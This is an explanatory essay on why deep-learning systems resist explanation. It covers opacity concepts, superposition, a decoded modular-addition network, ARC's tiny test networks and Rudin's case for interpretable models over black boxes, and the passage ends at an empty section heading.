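# Why deep-learning systems resist explanation, and whether performance alone can justify trust in them

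## What does it mean to say that a deep-learning system cannot be explained?

Deep learning is a method for building computer programs from examples. Engineers collect thousands or millions of cases with known answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program gives those answers. Such programs now read handwriting, translate between languages, flag tumours on scans and write essays. Their makers can print out every number inside one and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers call this opacity, and newspapers tend to call the program a black box. Some people think a bank or hospital should not act on an answer nobody can explain, while others think a long record of right answers is enough.

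In a 2018 interview with WIRED magazine, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop the training methods behind deep-learning systems, argued that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform and stop demanding explanations. He said that no simple rules describe what a trained network does, and that if such rules existed, programmers would have written them down long ago. He also said that people cannot explain most of what they do either, and make up a story when pressed. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) reports his advice to regulators and cites this last point as his reason for it.

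To get from his claims about networks and people to his advice to regulators, Hinton also needs the premise that a performance record gives a regulator everything an explanation would. That premise could be false even if he is right about networks and people. A test might miss a fault that inspecting the network would have caught, or a person whom an accurate system turned down might still be entitled to a reason.

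### One classifier, from pixels to answer

Hinton's favourite example, a network that recognises handwritten digits, is small enough to work through. Suppose a bank wants a program to read the digit in the amount box of a cheque, one of the early commercial uses of neural networks. A scanner turns the digit into a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 (white) and 1 (black).

A neural network is a formula that turns those 784 numbers into ten, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the largest number is the network's answer. The formula consists of many copies of one small calculation, called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In many networks, this function just replaces negative totals with zero. For example, if a neuron has inputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, weights of 0.5,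 −1.2 and 0.3, and a constant of −0.2, its total is 0.45 − 0.12 + 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.37. This is positive, so the neuron passes 0.37 to the next layer. If the bank's network has 100 neurons that each take all 784 pixels as input, and ten output neurons that each take the results of those 100, it has 78,400 + 1,000 = 79,400 weights.

Nobody chooses the weights. They start out random, and training sets them. The standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, each with its correct label. For each image a loss function measures how far the ten outputs are from the ideal ones (1 for the correct digit, 0 for the rest), for instance by adding up the squared differences. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

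new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

This is gradient descent, and backpropagation finds all the slopes, working from the output layer back towards the pixels. After many thousands of rounds, the engineers stop and try the network on a test set of images that they kept out of training. If it reads 98% of them correctly, that figure is a measure of its performance, meaning how often and how badly it errs on a stated task. The score supports a prediction about new cheques only if the test images are a fair sample of those the network will process.

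Suppose the network reads a digit on a cheque as "2". Every number used in the computation is available to anyone who wants to know why. At ten seconds a multiplication, a clerk with a calculator could redo the whole computation in between five and six weeks of full-time work. The clerk would also arrive at "2", but still wouldn't know what about the mark led to that answer. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) makes the general point that a deep network is fully transparent as mathematics, but its mathematics has no intelligible reading in terms of the thing it is about. A formula that predicts the price of a house from its floor area and age also consists of weights, but each weight means something, such as so many pounds per square metre, and a person can follow the formula from input to output. Researchers call that an interpretable model. In the digit reader,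 weight number 41,207 connects a pixel to a neuron that has no known meaning.

Hinton accepts all this but draws a different conclusion. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he said that such a network works by passing the image through its weights and functions to produce an answer. Anyone who wants to know more, he said, should look at the weights, or at a very large set of inputs with their outputs. He added that people want some other kind of explanation and think they could give one for how they recognise things themselves. When he asks them how they recognise a two, they offer a rule, and he then finds a two that breaks it, such as one with a vertical tail.

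The example is a good argument against expecting a short rule that covers every handwritten 2, but a weaker one against a customer who wants to know why the system read one mark on a cheque as it did. Even if no such rule exists, there may be a true and fairly short explanation of why this image gave this output.

### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Definitions usually start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. In his 2009 wording, which Müller quotes in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the things about the process that bear on whether to believe its result. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses a later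 and stronger version, essential opacity, in which the person cannot know all those elements because of the kind of creature they are.

Whether a network is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant". If only the multiplications count, the bank's network is not opaque to a clerk with six weeks to work through them. Hinton mentions training a digit reader with about half a billion weights, which would take the same clerk more than six centuries. If what the weights stand for also counts, both networks are opaque no matter how long the clerk works. Duede reads Humphreys in this wider way, and this is the reading that fits people's actual complaint.

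Opacity in Humphreys's sense is a relation between a system and a person, so the same network can be opaque to a customer and clear to an engineer. Opacity can also have different causes, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists the three that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. They apply to the cheque reader as follows.

- Secrecy: the bank keeps the weights to itself. A court order would cure this. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner does not publish it; its documentation indicates that it is not too complex for a person to follow.
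- Lack of expertise: the bank publishes the weights and the code, and the customer cannot read them. The customer can hire someone who can.
- The method itself: the expert has the weights and the code, has understood every line, and still cannot say why the mark came out as a two.

Only the last of these is specific to machine learning, and it is the one Hinton and his critics disagree about. A system is opaque in this narrower sense when people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can understand, even with full access to its code and numbers. Müller makes a similar distinction between shallow opacity, where the customer doesn't know the reasons but the institution could find them out, and standard opacity, where the experts don't know them either. He adds deep opacity, which no expert could remove even with the best efforts.

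In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency, and an expert can have one kind without another. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the overall rule that turns inputs into outputs. For the cheque reader, this would mean knowing the rule by which it identifies a two, which nobody knows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program carries out that rule. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) explains that in a network this means knowing how the arrangement of weights carries out the rule, and it is hard to say which weights do so without knowing the rule itself. Runtime transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including which version of the weights was used, on which machine, and with which scan. The bank can have this by keeping good logs. If the scanner cut off the bottom of a digit, the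 bank can find this out from the logs without a theory of the network.

Duede says that nobody can know which algorithm a network implements, because the network developed it on its own during training. That reason supports only the weaker claim that nobody knows the algorithm at the outset, since no person wrote it. Whether someone could work it out afterwards is a separate, empirical question, and the choice between Müller's standard and deep opacity depends on the answer.

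### What the network learned, and how

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that a trained network is opaque even though the training procedure is transparent enough that students in a first course write their own versions of backpropagation.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that knowing the training recipe still leaves part of the learning process unexplained. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of which real-world patterns the finished network has picked up, from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of the path the weights take during training and the effects that appear along the way. Florian Boge had earlier drawn much the same line between opacity about what a network learns and opacity about how it learns. An engineer can log all 79,400 weights at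 every step and still be unable to say why one run stalled and another, from a different random start, did not.

Hinton's example is that a large enough network can memorise randomly labelled images. When the same network is trained on correct labels, it finds the real structure and does well on new images, even though it could have memorised those labels too. He called this "very weird", offered a partial theory, and said it would be nice if researchers really understood it.

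A bank customer only needs to know what the network learned. An engineer deciding whether to retrain it on next year's cheques also needs a theory of how networks learn. Stein and Raidl expect progress on learning opacity to help with prediction opacity, since training produces the finished network, but this is still a hope.

### Explanations, causes and justifications

When a network reads the amount on a cheque as a two, "Why is it a two?" can be a question about the network or about the cheque. Explaining the model means saying why the network gave that output. Explaining the world means saying why the output is true of the world, which in this case is because the customer owed somebody two pounds and wrote that amount down. Nobody would confuse the two explanations for a cheque, but researchers can easily do so in science because they often use networks to study things they do not yet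 understand.

Duede describes a case in which mathematicians used a largely opaque network to study knots. They suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature, and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so a link very likely existed. The mathematicians then measured which geometric inputs most affected the network's error, found three that stood out, and used them to frame a conjecture. They wanted a proof, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on the network. They could therefore get an explanation of the knots while the network stayed nearly as opaque as before. It wasn't fully opaque, because the ranking of inputs was itself a small piece of explanation, and the mathematicians needed it.

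An explanation also has to be understood by the person receiving it. Sokol and Flach define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, which they say depends on what the listener already knows. Their example is the decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions. Most people can follow a small tree but not one with thousands of branches, even though both are equally open to inspection.

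Müller also distinguishes causes from justifications, a distinction that matters more for Hinton's argument. He says that someone who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants a justification as well as the causes of the refusal. A justification gives reasons that show the decision was proper. Either can be available without the other. Cheques carry the amount in words as well as figures, so a clerk who reads "two pounds" on the line below can justify paying out two pounds without knowing anything about the network. Now suppose that most of the twos in the training images came from a branch whose scanner left a grey line down the left edge, and that the network's answer depends on the line. "It said two because of the grey line" is then a faithful explanation, meaning that it reports what produced the output, but it gives no reason to pay. An explanation that cited the digit's curved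 top and flat base would sound far better, but it would be false.

### Trust and reliance

Trusting a system, in the sense used here, means relying on it for good reason. A clerk who pays whatever amount the screen shows relies on the network. Whether the clerk also trusts it depends on what reasons the clerk could give for relying on it.

Hinton thinks a record of correct results is a good reason for trust. He told AIhub that if he sees a lot of twos that a person has read correctly, he is fairly confident that the person can read the two on his cheque, and that looking inside the person's brain would add nothing. Doboszewski and Elder agree that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works, and cite philosophers' work on scientists and their microscopes. But they think scientists in their own field, astronomy, should trust machine learning only where other methods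 give an independent check on the results. Duede grants that high accuracy on a test set supports confidence in a network's outputs, but says that this alone typically falls short of what most scientific disciplines accept as justification.

The bank can verify the figures independently against the amount written in words. On a form with only figures, it would have to rely on the 98%.

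## Why does training produce networks that people cannot read?

The training program adjusted the cheque reader's 79,400 weights only to reduce the gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels, and nothing in that goal favours weights that a person can follow. Gradient descent finds a working procedure for recognising a 2 without anyone having thought of it, whereas a programmer has to think of the procedure before writing it, and so ends up with named quantities and separate steps that a colleague can read.

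The labels don't determine which procedure a network learns. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that learned, with 100% accuracy, to track whether a string of zeros and ones has so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. By the paper's criterion, two neurons were enough to carry the answer in ten networks, nineteen networks needed three, and one needed four. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks on memory and decision tasks and also found very different internal solutions among networks with equal scores. An engineer who has worked out how one network operates therefore can't assume that the next one works the same way.

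### More features than neurons

A network would be much easier to read if each neuron stood for one feature, meaning a recognisable property of the input, such as a curved top or a flat base. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image networks match a single feature, but that this seems rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming terms, depending on context.

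Elhage and colleagues explain such neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. It represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular mix of neuron values, and the directions overlap.

Suppose a network has two neurons and five features, A to E. The neurons' values can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, the first value across and the second up. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 from the centre, and the arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When A is present, the neurons take the values at the tip of its arrow, (1, 0). B gives (0.31, 0.95) and C gives (−0.81, 0.59). The next layer reads a feature by calculating how far the point lies along that feature's arrow, which takes only the multiplying and adding that every neuron does.

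If only A is present, the reading on A is 1, the readings on its neighbours B and E are 0.31, and those on C and D are −0.81. If A and C are both present, their vectors add up to (0.19, 0.59), which has length 0.62 and points exactly along B.

| Present in the input | Reading on A | on B | on C | on D | on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
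| B at 0.62 strength | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The last two rows are identical, so neither a later layer nor a person can tell A and C together from a weak B. The second neuron rises for both B and C and stays at zero for A, so someone who watched only that neuron would not find a single thing it stands for.

Training can still favour this arrangement, because leaving features out also costs something. For a simple network Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

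loss ≈ cost of the features left out + sum of the squared overlaps between stored features

With five equally important features, the network could store two at right angles and ignore three, for a total error of 3. The pentagon stores all five, but the overlaps between them produce an error of 5 × (2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 7.5. A purely linear network therefore does better storing only two. If the next layer replaces negative readings with zero, and only one feature is present at a time, the −0.81 overlaps add no error. The pentagon's total error is then 5 × 2 × 0.31², or just under 1, which is lower than the error from storing only two.

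Adding a constant of −0.31 to each reading removes the remaining noise. When only A is present, the reading is then 0.69 for A and zero for everything else. But the constant makes the error worse when A and C are both present. The reading is then 0.31 for B, which is absent, and zero for both A and C.

Features coincide less often when they are rarer. If each of five features is independently present in a tenth of inputs, two or more coincide in about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. Consistent with this, the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on five features of unequal importance stored more features when the features were rarer. When the features were almost always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

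Features stored in only two neurons overlap heavily. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large network could store many features with much less overlap. However, Elhage and colleagues used artificial data and wrote that it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks. They suspected that the neat shapes were partly a product of their set-up, and later work supports that suspicion. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that the arrangement of features depends on which ones tend to occur together, as the months of the year do. It also notes that the shapes researchers have found in language models differ from the regular ones that Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022.

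Even if researchers could separate the features, people might not understand them. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define a feature as something people have a concept for. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may have found important chemical structures that chemists have no name for yet.

### Parts that depend on other parts

Replacing negative totals with zero makes overlapping storage practical, but it also makes a network hard to analyse one part at a time. The neuron in the last section had inputs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, which gave a total of 0.37. Raising its third input by 0.1 raises its output by 0.03. But if the second input is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the total drops to −0.11, so the neuron outputs zero, and the same change to the third input has no effect. People can read the formula for house prices one term at a time because an extra square metre adds the same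 amount to the price of every house.

For any input, each neuron is either on or off, and each on-off pattern turns the network into a different linear formula. The cheque reader's 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros.

A person can check the formulas one by one when a network has very few neurons. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks intended as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. One of them has ten weights and finds the second-largest of two numbers. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, worked out the formula in each, and calculated from the weights alone that the network errs about once in 13,000 cases, close to the error rate it measured. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of successive steps in a network, so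 ARC does not expect this method to work for much deeper networks.

### Is the training process beyond understanding?

Stein and Raidl also argue that the training run itself is opaque because of properties it shares with complex systems in nature, such as the atmosphere or an animal population.

One reason is that training is sensitive to the starting weights, which engineers draw at random from some range. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which changing only the range shifted the test error by up to 12%, or determined whether training settled on a solution at all. These experiments show that the choice of range matters, but not that a tiny change to individual starting weights would have the same effect. Stein and Raidl themselves say that the exact values matter less than the method of choosing them.

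Training also involves feedback. The size of each weight's step depends on the slope of the loss, which depends on the current values of all the other weights, and every step changes the slope for the next one. Researchers struggle to find a usable formula for the path a realistic network's weights will take, so they have to run the training and generalise from what they observe. These generalisations have sometimes failed to replicate.

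Finally, training is sensitive to the data. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, an imperceptible change to a single training image flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples also matters. Training networks on simple shapes before varied ones changed their accuracy on new images.

Stein and Raidl argue that engineers could not remove these properties without fundamentally changing how networks learn, and conclude that some of the opacity "may be irreducible". But we could come to understand these properties even if we can't remove them. Stein and Raidl's example of feedback is a population of predators and prey, where two equations describe how the two populations rise and fall even though nobody can work out how each hunt will go. They acknowledge this in a footnote, and suggest at the end that a coarser description might help with networks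 too. They also grant that engineers have a complete and exact record of the process they study, which an ecologist never has. But engineers cannot predict how a given change will affect training without running it.

Researchers can already predict some of what training will produce. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points to scaling laws, which predict a network's final loss from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, and to a theory of extremely wide networks that predicts how the best step size changes as a network grows. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out a more ambitious goal, a "learning mechanics" that would also explain how and why particular mechanisms form during training. So far, researchers can predict overall quantities such as the loss, but not which features a network will learn. Stein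 and Raidl may well be right that nobody will ever predict the path of every weight, but their argument does not rule out a good theory of what those paths have in common.

### Hinton's argument from the missing rules

Hinton's reason for expecting no simple explanation has more to do with the task than with the training. Spelled out, the argument he gave in 2018 goes like this:

1. If a short set of rules could do what the network does, programmers would have written it long ago.
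2. They did not.
3. So no short set of rules does what the network does.
4. An explanation that people can grasp would have to be a short set of rules.
5. So the network has no explanation that people can grasp.

The first premise is reasonable where many capable people have searched for a long time, but people search in terms they already know, such as strokes, loops and corners for handwriting. They could miss a compact procedure that uses unfamiliar terms. The fourth premise leaves out explanations that are long but orderly. Nobody can hold the plans of an airliner in mind, yet engineers can say what each part does and how the parts fit together. Nguyen is more careful than Hinton here, and says only that a succinct description of what a network does may not exist.

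The argument also rests on the premise that networks are opaque because their tasks are difficult. If difficulty were the only cause, a network that learned a task with a one-line rule should be easy to read. Researchers have trained such networks and tried to read them.

### A network that researchers decoded

The best-known success is Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with one layer and 512 neurons. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

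Nobody told the network how to add, and its method turned out to be trigonometry. For 100 + 30 it works as follows.

1. The network places each number on a circle. In one version of the circle, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn. The number 100 then lands 44/113 of the way round and 30 lands 81/113 of the way round, after whole turns drop out.
2. It adds the two angles, which gives 125/113 of a turn, or 12/113 after dropping the whole turn. To do this it uses the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for sines.
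3. It compares the result with the position of every possible answer and scores each by the cosine of the angle between them. The number 17 also lands at 12/113, so the angle is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.
4. It does the same on four more circles, where each unit is worth 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts of 113, and adds up the scores.

The extra circles are necessary because a single circle gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. On the first circle, the wrong answer 25 lands 1/113 of a turn from the right answer, 17, and scores 0.998, against 1 for 17. On the second, 25 lands almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 would score 1.4.

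People can easily see patterns that don't affect what a network does, so Nanda and colleagues tested the account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made it perform worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the simple trigonometric formulas those neurons seemed to follow, and accuracy did not change. The other 79 neurons fit such formulas less well, and the whole account explains about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. They therefore have good evidence that the network uses the algorithm they identified, though some of its numbers remain unexplained.

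This result counts against Hinton's first premise. The network's procedure fits on half a page, and no programmer would have written it, because programmers already had an easier way to add. A search for rules people would write would have missed it.

It also bears on Stein and Raidl's argument, because they list grokking among the training phenomena that researchers are still struggling to explain. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly does well on both. Here the jump came after about 10,000 rounds of training. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage. The circle method began to form around 1,400 rounds in and was in place by about round 9,400, before the jump. Weight decay, a part of the training that constantly pushes weights to be smaller, then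 removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

Stein and Raidl expect an understanding of training to help people read finished networks. In this case, though, Nanda and colleagues had to read the finished network before they could explain its training, and they still could not predict when such a jump would occur.

The network was also unusually easy to read. Most of its neurons dealt with a single frequency, so they had little of the overlap that makes neurons ambiguous. It had one task and one mechanism, and the researchers could check every possible input. Even so, they report that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

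### What researchers have decoded since

Several later successes closely resemble this one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach from addition on a clock to the operations of other mathematical groups. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that did the sums with pictures. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* mentions work from 2025 in which language models place whole numbers along a helix and use it for the same kind of addition.

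The circle method is not the only possible result. According to a summary of the paper *The Clock and the Pizza* by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, training produces a surprising variety of solutions even for problems this simple. Other researchers are trying to split a language model's weights into readable parts, as in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), but even a small network is hard to explain completely.

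In a less encouraging case, the researcher Stephen Casper ran an interpretability contest. He trained a transformer on labels that followed a secret rule he had written, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, he marked the challenge as solved, but with an asterisk. The winning entry had not found the rule but made a strong case that finding it was not practical.

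Hinton's argument is harder to apply to the networks in AlgZoo, because any programmer can write down a rule like "find the second-largest number." Under ARC's strict standard, an explanation of such a network must yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less understands by this standard has 32 weights. The next one it seriously attempted has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time.

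ARC partly explained the larger network. One neuron roughly records the largest number so far, leaving out the latest one, and a few others record the largest with some other position left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand. Every neuron's role in it is known, and it is right 99% of the time. But ARC did not manage to match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handmade one, and most of the eleven it could not isolate have denser connections. People can write the rule for this task and build a readable network that does it better than the trained one, but ARC did not work out how the trained one does it.

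## Must a more powerful model be harder to explain?

ARC got stuck on a network with 432 weights, and large language models have billions, which seems to suggest that more powerful models will be harder to explain. "Harder to explain" could mean that people will find it harder to say how a model reaches its outputs, or that the model will teach them less about whatever it predicts. These claims need separate evidence, because a storm-forecasting network might become harder to read and still teach meteorologists more about storms.

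### Where the idea of a trade-off comes from

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known statement of the idea that a more powerful model is harder to explain. Leo Breiman was a statistician who had worked as a consultant for thirteen years, and he liked readable models. In the late 1970s he fitted a decision tree to Colorado court records to find out why criminal cases took so long, and he explained the tree to a room of judges. One question in the tree was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. On his way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known all along that District N was dragging its feet.

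Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He preferred the random forest, which grows perhaps 100 trees, with each tree's questions chosen partly at random, and combines their predictions by majority vote. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how 100 trees produced a majority. He compared the two methods on ten data sets, including these five.

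| Task | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Type of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model worked.

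Fifteen years later many researchers took the trade-off for granted. Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, wrote that deep networks and forests are usually more accurate, while small trees and short rule lists are usually easier to understand. He thought this limited the accuracy of the models a hospital could safely use, since doctors need to be able to check and correct them. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart that showed accuracy and explainability trading off along a smooth curve. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart wasn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

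Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also asks which readable models people are using in this comparison. Breiman gave his B to trees grown by CART, a 1984 program that chooses its questions by rules of thumb, without checking whether a different set would make a better tree. Computers can now search for the best small tree in seconds or minutes, so comparing a 1984 tree with a 2018 deep network mostly measures 34 years of progress.

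### Size makes any model harder to read

Some of the difficulty of explaining neural networks comes from their size, and simpler models can have the same problem. A decision tree three yes-or-no questions deep has at most 2³ = 8 endings, which fit on an index card. A tree twenty questions deep has up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take almost a year and a half of full-time work, even if every question were in plain English.

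A large tree's individual decisions are still easier to explain than a network's. If a bank uses the twenty-question tree to refuse a loan, it can give the applicant the twenty answers that led to the refusal, and those answers explain the decision completely and faithfully. Rudin notes that logical models in general can be large and still have a short explanation for each case. The cheque reader runs its entire formula for every digit, so an account of one answer starts out as long as an account of the whole network. A bigger model is therefore always harder to survey, but how much harder its individual outputs are to explain depends on the kind of model.

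### Rudin's case that the trade-off is often a myth

Rudin's main claim is about tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age, debt or number of past arrests. On data like these, she says, deep networks and forests often do no better than a short list of rules. Her best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS, the American courts' secret reoffending program. The whole model is as follows:

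1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, both for people who were arrested again and for people who weren't. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, found the list by looking for the one with the lowest value of

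share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS could rule out most of them without trying them, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms with three. The rules' flaws are also easy to see. The first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even if he has no criminal record, and a defence lawyer could point this out in court.

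But COMPAS is a poor stand-in for deep learning, because experts designed it from questionnaires, without machine learning. The comparison shows that a court could replace an expensive secret tool with a free public one, but not whether a neural network could predict better than either. Rudin cites other studies that found standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones about equally accurate at predicting reoffending across many types of crime.

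Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported in a 2001 comment on Breiman's essay that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's 2,000-weight neural network on the same test data. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is the norm for this kind of problem.

In 2018 the same company, by then called FICO, ran a contest in explainable machine learning that asked entrants to build a black box to predict which borrowers would default, and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models predicted defaults just as well as the black boxes. Her team ignored the instructions and entered an additive model, which scores each feature of a borrower separately and adds up the scores. The entry won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin has a stake in both the Florida and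 the FICO examples, but Hoadley, who had no stake in her argument, reported the same pattern 17 years earlier.

### The argument from many good models

Rudin also has an argument for why readable models should often do so well. It starts from Breiman's observation that very different models often have almost the same error. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for an equation, and many of those equations come within 1% of the best. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starts and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

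Rudin calls all the models whose error is close to the best one's the Rashomon set. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently, because one of them loses a job.
2. No model can predict the chance part, and a very flexible model will do worse on new cases if it fits the accidents of its training data.
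3. So when there is a lot of chance involved, many different models end up with about the same error.
4. Simple models can closely imitate many complicated ones.
5. So the set of good models probably contains a simple one.

The fourth premise is essential, because a large set of good models could consist entirely of models that nobody can read. Breiman's 32 solutions were all neural networks. The 30 models that learned to track odd and even were also neural networks, and having so many did not make any of them easier to understand. In Rudin's explicit version of the premise, the simple class of models has to represent the complicated class well enough. People mostly find out by trying whether it does so for a given problem.

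Breiman's table only partly fits the argument. For diabetes, the single tree was almost as accurate as the forest, which got nearly a quarter of cases wrong. But the forest also got 22% of the glass samples wrong, and its error rate there was more than eight percentage points lower than the tree's. A high error rate can come from chance or from having only 214 samples, and the table doesn't show which.

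Starting with a readable model can also help people find errors in the data, as Rudin's work on New York City's power grid suggests. Her team was trying to predict fires and explosions in manholes from messy records, some from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. But engineers at the power company could read the simple models and tell the team what looked wrong, and correcting the data improved the predictions more than changing methods did.

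She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well an interpretable model does on the same task. This rule seems easy to defend even for someone who doubts the Rashomon argument, since companies would only have to run the comparison.

### Images, speech and language

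Rudin limits her claims for short rules. In her reply to Breiman, she says that extremely complex neural networks now dominate computer vision and language processing, and attributes this to the absence of noise. If a photograph shows a chair, the right label is always "chair", so chance sets no minimum error and a more complicated model can keep improving.

Reading the bank's cheques is one of these cases. On handwritten digits from postal codes, Breiman's single tree got about one in six wrong, while a neural network tailored to the task got 5.1% wrong, or about one in twenty. A bank would not accept the tree's error rate to get a readable model.

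Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. The next word of a text is partly a matter of chance, since the same opening can continue in many ways, yet large networks predict it far better than any short set of rules. In images, sound and text, the raw inputs mean little by themselves. A tree for reading digits would have to use tests such as whether pixel 212 is darker than 0.4, and three such tests would be no more informative to a reader than a million. The Colorado judges could follow Breiman's tree because "District N" already meant something to them. With pixels, a model first has to find features worth testing, which deep networks do well but in a way people cannot read. Rudin's original claim, which was about data with "naturally meaningful features", allows for this better than her later explanation does.

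Rudin has also tried to make image networks partly readable. Her group adds a layer at the end of a network to compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To classify a photograph of a bird, the network computes how closely its head resembles the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and its throat resembles another's, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were made from. Because they do compute the answer from the similarities, the explanation is faithful for that final step. But the earlier layers determine how similar two heads are, and those layers are as opaque as before. A birdwatcher who disagrees about the throat can see which comparison was wrong, but not what caused the error.

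For these tasks people have to choose among large networks, so the relevant question is whether the larger ones are harder to explain.

### What experiments on scale have found

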